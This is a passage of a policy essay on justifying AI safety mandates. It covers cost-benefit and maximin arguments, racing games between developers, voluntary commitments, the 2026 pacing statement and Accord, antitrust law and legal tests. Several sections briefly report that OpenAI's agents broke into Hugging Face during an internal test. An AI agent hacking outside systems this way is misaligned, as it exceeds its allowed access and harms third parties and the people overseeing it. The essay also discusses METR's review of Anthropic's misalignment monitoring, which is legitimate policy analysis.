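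Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this kind of analysis to AI. In their model, each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some sectors would then be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. The best plan is to adopt the technology slowly, starting where it could do the least harm, and to speed up as confidence grows.

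In their illustration, the chance that a disaster will ever come starts at 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors that use the technology could not switch back, and the damage in each would be one to five times its output. On these assumptions, 20 years without a disaster would reduce the 20% to about 8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster. The faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because its greater abilities would also make a disaster more damaging, though this holds only when the potential damage is large.

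Unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that vary by sector, or a temporary ban in the sectors with the most potential for harm. So the result supports a mandate even though the calculation takes full account of the sceptics' initial 80% chance of being right.

The 40 and 60 years are not forecasts, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how little anyone knows about the right inputs. They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how few sectors use the technology. If people learn mainly by using it, some early adoption would be worth the risk. The model is about where businesses use AI, so it is less useful for deciding how fast developers should train it.

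### Planning for the worst

All these calculations need at least a rough estimate of p, but maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, does not. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with two gambles. In one you will either receive $100 or be shot, and in the other you will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second looks much wiser.

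Tokson thinks maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, suits AI. Tokson argues that regulating a new technology is better than waiting for clearer numbers when the technology carries a meaningful risk of catastrophe and nobody can calculate its costs and benefits. On this view, the sceptics' chance of being right hardly matters, provided the danger is a serious possibility.

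Ignoring probability can lead to absurd results. Phillips-Robins imagines a heart drug that would save thousands of lives, with a 0.001% chance that its trials missed a problem that could harm millions. Maximin requires the regulator to reject the drug. A supporter of maximin can reply that the rule applies only when the probabilities are unknown and the threat is plausible. But deciding which threats are plausible enough takes some estimate of their probability, and Phillips-Robins thinks policymakers who have that estimate might as well use it in a cost-benefit analysis.

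Rawls, who made maximin famous in his theory of justice, recommended it only when the person choosing can't estimate the probabilities, cares little about gains beyond a guaranteed minimum, and faces alternatives with outcomes that one could hardly accept. Sunstein objects that people do care about what they would give up, since eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. This objection is strong against a ban on advanced AI, which would make society give up a great deal, but weak against a rule that developers monitor their hacking tests, which would make it give up almost nothing.

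Mandates have terrible worst cases too. A mandate could delay the cure for a disease that kills millions, or let a less careful country get ahead and lose control of its own system. An official with emergency powers over AI could use them to stay in office. When every option might end in catastrophe, maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, gives no clear answer. Phillips-Robins makes the same point about research on new pathogens, which might prevent the next pandemic or cause it. No realistic AI law would remove the worst case, so someone who compares only worst cases can't distinguish a law that makes catastrophe less likely from one that does nothing.

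Tokson accepts that regulation could be wrong if policymakers judge that the benefits it impedes probably outweigh the harms. That is sensible, but it brings back the comparison that maximin avoids. Sunstein would have regulators ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much they would lose by guarding against it. They can often answer both questions without probabilities. If a technology might yield $2 billion a year or lose $10 million, banning it to avoid the loss would usually be foolish. But Sunstein considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he thinks AI may be such a case.

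### Tiny chances of vast losses

If L is large enough, the chance that the sceptics are right can become irrelevant even in an ordinary calculation. The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God is rational because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for AI as Normal Technology, see the same reasoning in parts of the AI safety community. Bostrom's calculation about future lives is an example, because it gives priority to reducing the risk of extinction, however small that risk is.

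According to Phillips-Robins, the judge Richard Posner estimated the cost of human extinction at no less than $600 trillion. Using that figure for L in the running example lowers the threshold from 4% to about 0.07%. Counting trillions of future people could lower it so far that the calculation would go against the sceptics even if they were 99.9999% likely to be right. The same reasoning could stop almost any technology. Posner's example is the particle accelerator, which some scientists once suggested had a tiny chance of collapsing the Earth into a dense sphere.

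Phillips-Robins asks us to compare saving one life for certain with a 99.999% chance of saving a million. Nearly everyone would prefer the second. If we then make the chance slightly smaller and the number of lives vastly larger, the new option seems better again. After enough repetitions, we end up preferring an option that will almost certainly save nobody. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject one of the steps, even though each seemed reasonable.

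Phillips-Robins suggests that policymakers do the calculation but also make a plausible case in words, because a huge claimed benefit is itself a reason to distrust the estimate behind it. A policy that supposedly saves billions of lives is more likely than a modest one to rest on a mistake. Any given restriction also has a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe. Anyone who counts one-in-a-million chances in favour of a restriction has to count those against it too, which makes it hard to know whether the total favours the restriction.

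Narayanan and Kapoor extend the objection to much larger probabilities. With billions of lives at stake, they warn, even a 1% risk would justify drastic measures, such as stopping AI development, on very little evidence. But people often act on risks that small, as when they insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that. Narayanan and Kapoor's real objection here is that they see no good evidence for the 1%, which would be a problem even if the stakes were modest.

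### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments can justify spending much more to prevent catastrophes without giving any weight to future generations. They consider a set of US government measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that the measures would reduce by 0.1 percentage points the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people.

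Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population. For 330 million Americans, the reduction would therefore save about 181,500 lives on average. The US Department of Transportation values a life at between about $7 million and $16.5 million when it assesses safety rules. At the lowest value, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Such analyses discount future benefits, and a rate of 7% a year for ten years reduces this one to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About $517 billion of it would go to Americans alive today.

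The estimate that the measures would cut risk by 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 is more realistic, and the measures would break even at about 0.06. A sceptic who put the total risk for the decade below 0.06% would have to reject the measures, because a government can't remove more risk than exists. Shulman and Thornley start from a total of about 1.85%, based on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord that include a 10% risk from AI over a century.

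Shulman and Thornley's package would compel AI developers to do very little. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and at most about $10 billion would pay for research on AI safety and governance. Taxpayers would have to fund the package, but it wouldn't stop anyone from building a model. Shulman and Thornley also advise against basing policy on the value of future generations, since that could demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject it.

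The Stanford economist Jones (2025) reaches even larger numbers in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*. Jones starts from the pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head.

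How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works. Jones's main case assumes that:

- AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, at the end of a ten-year period.
- Spending could eliminate at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the part that can be eliminated.
- Future generations count for nothing.

The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including extinction risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP across the simulations. Spending at least 1% was best in 65% of them, and spending nothing was best in 33%.

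One percent of American GDP is about $280 billion a year, so even the low end of these results is far more than the $20 billion law in the running example would cost. But the figures depend on guesses about how well money reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. The 8.1% averages the best answers for people who each know which simulation they are in. A government doesn't know that, so the figure isn't a recommendation. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he can't say exactly what the right number is.

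The model's result still depends heavily on whether the sceptics are right. If the extinction risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, and nothing else changed, the best amount to spend would be zero. The sceptical forecasters who put the risk at 0.12% for the whole century could accept all of Jones's other assumptions and reasonably choose to spend nothing.

Jones also thinks that AI companies' decisions impose huge costs on others, so an unregulated market will almost certainly produce a bad result. He asks whether governments should tax AI chips and use the money for safety research. Such a tax would be a mandate, but a developer who thought the danger was imaginary could pay it and keep building.

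## When voluntary action is not enough

A developer that thinks the danger is imaginary has little reason to pay for a voluntary safety measure, and its rivals can't force it to. Voluntary measures may be easier to justify than mandates, but they can leave people unprotected, since a disaster may come from a company that declined to adopt them.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each of five frontier developers has a 2% chance a year of causing a disaster if it is careless and a 0.2% chance if it is careful. If all five are careless, the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6% a year. If four of them become careful, it falls to 2.8%, and if the fifth joins them, it falls to 1%. The four volunteers achieve most of the reduction, but the company that held out then accounts for about 70% of the remaining risk.

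The volunteers might also make the holdout more dangerous. If caution slows them down, the holdout may win their customers and build the most capable model. If that doubled its chance of causing a disaster to 4%, the total risk would be 4.8%. This is still half the original risk, but the four volunteers would be giving up market position to achieve it, and they might not keep doing so.

### Two developers, two games

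Suppose two developers, A and B, can each be careful or race, and the leaders of both believe that racing is dangerous. The payoffs below combine everything a developer cares about, including its profits and the chance of a disaster. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B is careful | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by being careful if B is careful (4 rather than 3) and by racing if B races (2 rather than 0). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Neither company wants to take advantage of the other's caution, but each has to trust the other before it can risk being careful.

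The table shows how much trust they need. If A thinks the probability that B will be careful is q, being careful is worth 4q to A on average, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Being careful is better for A only if q is above two-thirds. Two companies that would both prefer to be careful may race because each thinks the other is only 60% likely to be careful.

A promise from B may not help much. Even if B meant to race, it would want A to be careful, because B would then get 3 instead of 2. So B would promise to be careful either way. Inspection by outsiders is better evidence. If it raised A's confidence that B would be careful from 60% to 80%, being careful would be worth 3.2 to A and racing only 2.8.

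Now raise the lone racer's payoff to 5, perhaps because whoever gets ahead takes most of the market.

| | B is careful | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

A now does better by racing whatever B does, since it gets 5 instead of 4 if B is careful and 2 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both companies race and get 2, although both would rather have the 4 they would get if both were careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't solve it, because A would race even if it were certain that B would be careful.

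Axios described the frontier developers' position in July 2026 as a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. That division seems about right, because a company that lets in outside evaluators gives up little of its lead, while one that stops training for six months may give up all of it. Voluntary action is therefore more promising for spreading safety practices than for slowing development.

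Companies may also be able to change the payoffs. Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top" and says many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and reports that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If being careful attracts staff and customers, a company that races alone gains less, and the 5 in the second table might fall back to 3. The evidence for this is mostly Amodei's own account. He also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead accelerates the whole field.

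### Whom a binding rule coerces

Suppose a law fines any company 3 points for racing. In the second game, a lone racer now gets 2 instead of 5, which is less than the 4 it would get by being careful. If both race, each gets −1, so either would do better to be careful even if the other raced. Both companies are therefore careful and get 4 each, and nobody pays the fine. The fine also works in the first game, mainly by giving each company a reason to trust that the other will be careful.

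In the second game, a company that believes in the danger would most like a rule that binds only its rival, which would be worth 5 to it. But it would rather have a rule that binds both companies, worth 4, than no rule, worth 2, so a law that restricts both still leaves it better off.

A sceptic sees different payoffs because the payoffs depend on the size of the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) illustrates this with a game in which players choose to be safe or unsafe in each round. Two safe players earn 1 each and two unsafe players earn 2 each, but unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Over a whole race, two players who are always safe earn 59 each on average, including their share of a prize. Two who are always unsafe earn an average of 68 × (1 − p) each, where p is the chance that they lose everything.

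The two results are equal when p is about 13%. Someone who puts p at 20% expects 54.4 from an unsafe race and would welcome a rule that made both players safe. Someone who puts it at 5% expects 64.6, and the same rule would lower their expected result by 5.6. The 13% figure depends on numbers the researchers chose and is based only on the players' own losses, so it would be lower if the players also cared about harm to outsiders. Still, the example shows that two companies with the same technology and the same greed can disagree about whether a rule helps them because they estimate p differently.

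So a safety mandate coerces mainly the sceptics, and it may coerce far fewer companies than it binds. But a company that believes in the danger may still object if it thinks a particular rule is useless, or if it is so far ahead that it expects to win the race safely. It may also object if a dangerous competitor in another country stays outside the law, since it would then be the careful company that gets 0.

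### What became of earlier promises

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House about safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined later. The companies meant to keep the commitments until regulations covered the same issues. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed rubric for each commitment and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed.

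OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company scored zero if it published no evidence of keeping the promise, and one with excellent security might have good reason to say little about it. But a rival deciding whether to be careful can't rely on security it knows nothing about.

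Twenty companies made further promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. They also promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would do this. By late 2025, eight of the twenty had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

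In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the twelve frameworks that existed against 65 weighted criteria adapted from standards in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18%. A company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%, so most companies could improve greatly without inventing anything. The standard is demanding for such a young industry, and the scores measure what companies wrote, not how they behaved. Where the wording is vague, it is often impossible to tell whether a company has kept its commitment.

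The promise to stop is the most valuable of these commitments and the hardest to keep. OpenAI's safety policy defines a "critical" level of risk at which the company has pledged to pause development until it can build better controls. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, several outside experts thought the incident might have reached that level, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI did not confirm this, but it did pause some training. Under a voluntary policy, the company itself decides whether it has reached the threshold at which it must stop.

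Companies have also rewritten their promises. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards for them. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on.

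Both changes fit the payoff tables, where a company that is careful alone gets 0. They also show how weak voluntary promises can be. If each company's caution depends on its rivals' caution, one careless release can give all the others a reason to be less careful.

Anthropic has gone further than most in letting outsiders check its work. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think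 the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so people who read only that version would have been too reassured.

Third-party reviews of whether AI companies follow their own safety frameworks remain rare. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies do so. It names only Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, as having committed to commission such reviews.

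After a leak of poisonous gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the American chemical industry's trade association created a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt codes of good environmental and safety practice but faced no explicit penalties for ignoring them. In a study published in 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with non-members, using the toxic emissions that factories had to report to the government and adjusting for the factories' size and type of business. They found no evidence that the programme made members improve faster, and members seemed to improve more slowly than non-members.

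King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can join for the reputation and then do little. A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that toxicity-weighted emissions from members' plants were about 16% higher than those from comparable plants outside the programme. Chemical emissions aren't a close match for the risks of AI, and frontier developers are few enough to watch one another more closely than thousands of factories could. Still, the comparison with non-members makes this better evidence than any scorecard of AI companies, which can't show what the companies would have done without their promises. Researchers could test whether the voluntary programme worked because a mandate required plants to report their emissions.

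### Pacing the frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. The statement later reached 1,386 signatories, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

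The statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this was wise, because people could sign without agreeing about how large the danger was or whether it was time to act. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found the statement too soft, complaining that phrases such as "address emerging risks" could refer as easily to today's security problems as to the end of humanity.

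Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. According to an early count that Mowshowitz quotes, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's signed. Hardly anyone from xAI seems to have done so. The statement therefore doesn't show what most employees think, but many of the people who decide how these companies train their models signed it despite an obvious financial reason not to.

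On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which went beyond the statement by calling for a slower pace now. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He argued that researchers can learn far more from today's models, and that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk.

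The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that this is possible and verifiable.

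Anthropic committed only to the first step, which is also the only one a company can take alone. The order of the steps fits the two games quite well. Evaluators can build the trust that a stag hunt requires, but if racing is always a company's best option, the second step is needed as well. WLRN reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said they agreed with Amodei. They risked little by saying so, since none of them had to slow down unless the others did.

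Even legislators turned to voluntary action. On 3 September, the sponsors of the state frontier laws in New York, Illinois and California asked all the developers to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately, with independent verification. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) made the request in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, but they stressed that an agreement would not replace government action.

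The companies did reach an agreement that month, although it said nothing about pace. On 29 September, the day after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits". Each company agreed to:

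- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they don't hack into other systems;
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
- set up an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and oversee the fixes.

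The Accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Hürriyet Daily News (2026) notes that it is not legally enforceable. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, point out that companies were already doing some of what they agreed to, or had already promised to do it.

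The outside audits are the most useful part, because METR's review shows how much an outsider can find. But under the Accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's board. If the company keeps the reports private, its rivals learn little about how careful it is, so the audits don't build trust between them. A company can also hire a lenient auditor and still claim to have kept its word.

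The Accord says that it may make sense over time to turn its steps into laws or regulations. Trump seemed less open to this. On the same day, he promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails".

### The case for acting voluntarily first

Voluntary action is still useful despite the failures of earlier promises, because it is often much faster than legislation. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in the same essay that proposed them, and by November it had begun working with some. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argues that companies should set standards together while legislators work on laws, because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly. In a post quoted in Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026), Pachocki similarly hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace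 until the industry had shared safety standards.

Voluntary measures also let people try out a practice before a law requires it. The safety frameworks that companies wrote for themselves became the basis for reporting duties in several laws. Reviews of whether companies follow those frameworks may also become legal requirements, since a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI mentioned them after Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission some. If Anthropic's embedded evaluators need access to training data, or leak trade secrets, legislators can learn that from one company instead of imposing a flawed requirement on all of them. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the Accord as a step towards an industry standard. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he calls it positive in many ways but thinks it leaves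 important questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

This benefit depends on someone reporting the results, including the bad ones. If a company wants to avoid a mandate, its trial may show mainly that it can find a cheap way to comply.

Critics can also ask why companies that want rules don't follow them now. This is a fair challenge when a measure would do little harm to a company's market position. A developer can already hire more safety researchers, monitor its hacking tests or publish its audit reports, and a company that does none of these while calling for a law deserves suspicion. Anthropic has partly met this challenge with its evaluators and its six-week delay.

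The challenge is weaker for measures that only work if everyone takes them. In the second game, a company that races while lobbying for a rule against racing isn't necessarily a hypocrite, because being careful alone would give it a payoff of 0 and leave the careless company in the lead. A taxpayer who supports higher taxes but doesn't send the treasury a donation is in a similar position. But a company that wanted to look responsible and was sure the law would never pass would probably behave the same way, so lobbying is better evidence of sincerity if it supports specific bills that could pass.

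According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, Meta head Mark Zuckerberg argues that companies have a strong incentive to fix their models' behavior themselves because customers won't buy a dangerous product. That is a good reason to expect companies to take care voluntarily when the customer is the likely victim. But the attack on Hugging Face came from an internal OpenAI test, not from a product Hugging Face had chosen to buy.

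### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

If slowing down alone would put a company too far behind its competitors, they could all agree to slow down together, but in the United States such an agreement might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and its main targets include competitors who agree to produce less so that they can charge more. A court could see an agreement among AI developers to delay better models in much the same way.

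*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts normally weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they treat some agreements as illegal in themselves, without examining their actual effects. These include price fixing and "naked" limits on output, which serve no purpose except to restrict production. If a court put a pacing agreement in that category, even a compelling safety argument would probably not make it legal.

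The Supreme Court has previously rejected safety as a defense for restricting competition. A professional society of engineers had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court ruled against the society in 1978 because it thought that Congress had already decided in favor of competition, and that the engineers couldn't replace that decision with their own view of what was safe.

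The legal risk of a pacing agreement therefore depends on what the companies promise. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to slow development collectively with a plan to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much safer legally, but it leaves every company free to develop AI as fast as it wants. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told Clubic that the companies had limited their own options by talking about a slowdown. He thought they should have emphasized common safety protocols, with later releases as a side effect.

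Other lawyers are more optimistic. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. This is plausible, because a catastrophe would destroy a great deal of output, but the argument works only if the judge accepts the believers' view of the risk. A judge who shared the sceptics' view would consider only the products that the agreement kept off the market.

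Competition law allows many other kinds of cooperation. In 2014, the federal agencies that enforce it said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests treating AI model flaws and incident reports similarly. Each company may also decide independently to slow its own development. The law can even punish companies for agreeing to be less safe. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean up their exhaust beyond what the law required.

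Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that the AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Officials have been unenthusiastic. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who was running the antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety and invited the companies to discuss specific concerns.

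Official guidance would not fully protect AI developers that coordinate from antitrust claims. Mondaq points out that guidance can limit what the agencies do but doesn't bind private parties, who can sue for themselves. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a new lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading developers to slow technological progress. Guidance is also scarce. *The “Safety” Cartel*, from aicentral, reports that the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by the summer of 2026.

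The officials' suspicion is reasonable, because a cartel and a sincere safety agreement can look alike from outside. Both delay new products and may raise the profits of the companies that already lead. If the companies chose the pace themselves, customers would have to trust that they had chosen it for safety. An exemption would also not restrain a developer that refused to join the agreement.

A law that set the pace would avoid both problems. Companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring with one another, and the statute would bind the developer that refused to join. The legislature would also have to defend the chosen pace in public, against sceptics who think any delay is a waste. Competition law therefore strengthens the case for a mandate on pace, because it may forbid the gentler alternative, a voluntary agreement.

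## What a stronger justification has to show

Competition law may leave a statute as the only safe way for AI developers to slow down together, but that doesn't make every such statute a good one. "More justification" is little use to a legislator until it becomes a set of questions to ask about a bill. The argument so far suggests five conditions:

1. There is evidence of a specific danger.
2. The rule is likely to reduce that danger.
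3. No cheaper means would do as well, which is the least-burden condition.
4. The cost is in proportion to the harm the rule is likely to prevent.
5. Somebody can revise or end the rule if it turns out to be wrong.

A careful company would ask about the first four before spending its own money. But a law also has to include some way to end it, because companies can't drop it at will as they can a voluntary measure. It also has to do better than the voluntary measure, which is often cheaper.

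These are matters of degree. Weak evidence of an enormous danger may justify a rule that imposes little burden, and a rule that expires in a year needs less evidence than a permanent one.

### What courts would ask

European courts already use a similar list, known as the proportionality test. The Court of Justice of the European Union asks whether a measure suits its aim, whether a less onerous one would achieve it, and whether the disadvantages are out of proportion to the aim. The test applies to the EU's AI Act, but the Court is lenient when legislators have made a complicated policy choice. In *Fedesa* (1990), companies that sold veterinary drugs challenged a ban on giving certain hormones to livestock, partly because they saw no scientific evidence of danger. The Court upheld the ban, saying it would overturn such a measure only if it was "manifestly inappropriate". In a 1998 case about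 mad cow disease, it added that EU institutions may protect people's health before the seriousness of a risk is fully apparent. An AI company that doubted the danger could make the Court consider its costs, but would probably lose.

Strict scrutiny is the American legal test that sounds most like Amodei's conditions. It requires the government to show that a law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, which usually means that no less restrictive law would work. Courts mainly use this test when a law burdens a fundamental right or classifies people by race. For ordinary economic regulation, they ask only whether legislators could rationally have thought the law would serve a legitimate purpose. In 1955 the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription, although it accepted that the requirement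 might be needless and wasteful. In 1993 it said that legislators may even rely on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data".

Courts would probably apply this weaker standard to a federal law that required tests before a model's release, so under the US Constitution the law would need much less evidence than Amodei asks for.

Free speech is the main exception, and it could affect even the least coercive AI laws. Courts may treat a transparency law as compelled speech because it requires companies to publish information. In 2024 a federal appeals court applied strict scrutiny to parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and extremism. Courts are more lenient when a law requires only plain facts, such as a list of ingredients. An incident report is similarly factual, but a developer's assessment of catastrophic risk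 is closer to an opinion. A company sceptical of the risk might therefore have a better constitutional case against having to describe it than against a rule that delayed its product for months. Since the strictness of the legal test doesn't depend on how much a rule coerces, legislators have to apply the five conditions themselves.

### Rules worth having even if the sceptics are right

Some rules avoid most of the dispute. In an AI as Normal Technology essay on extinction forecasts, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". For example, repairing a hospital's software protects patients from human hackers as well as from AI agents, and testing sewage for new viruses can reveal a natural epidemic.

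DNA orders are another example. Mowshowitz mentions an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. A law requiring suppliers to check their orders would make an attack harder whether the attacker got help from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague, even if the chatbot's developer ignored American law. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) devotes its second half to defences of this general kind, and warns that stockpiles and disease surveillance take years to build.

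Economists have a model for rules that cost the doubters little. In 2003 Colin Camerer, Samuel Issacharoff and three co-authors proposed "asymmetric paternalism", which favors rules that greatly help people who make mistakes and hardly burden people who don't. A cooling-off period for door-to-door sales lets an impulsive buyer cancel, while a buyer who is sure loses almost nothing. Leaving out the effect on companies' profits, such a rule is worth having when

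pB > (1 − p)C + I

Here p is the share of people who make the mistake, B is the benefit to each of them, C is the cost to each of the others, and I is the cost per person of running the rule.

For AI, p is the probability that the danger is real, B is the rule's benefit if it is, and C is the rule's burden if it isn't. Suppose, using invented figures, that monitoring hacking tests costs $50 million a year, including enforcement, and prevents $60 million in ordinary break-ins and wasted work. The rule then saves $10 million a year even if p is zero, so a sceptic has no financial reason to oppose it.

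The analogy is imperfect because a cooling-off period is sure to help somebody, since some buyers are always impulsive, while an AI rule may help nobody if the danger turns out to be imaginary. But the AI rule also protects people other than those it restrains, so it doesn't have to overcome the usual objection to paternalism.

A bigger problem is that such rules may be too weak. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. Better hospital software would do little against an AI system that had taken over the internet. A government that adopted only rules no sceptic could regret would let the least worried people decide how much protection everyone else gets. The 60-to-90-day wait in Amodei's proposed law could never qualify as such a rule, because it would burden developers of safe models about as much as developers of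 unsafe ones.

### Disclosure and audits

Legislators have proposed much stronger measures too. In rough order of compulsion, the main American ones are:

| Measure | Main demand | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, a shorter deadline for reporting incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |
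| Illinois' SB 315 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits | Signed in July 2026, audits start in 2028 |
| Amodei's June proposal | Outside testing, with a government power to block models | No law yet |
| Frontier Act | Audits, licensed assessors, emergency orders | Under revision in the House |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A permanent ban and a pause in advanced development | Introduced in September 2026 |

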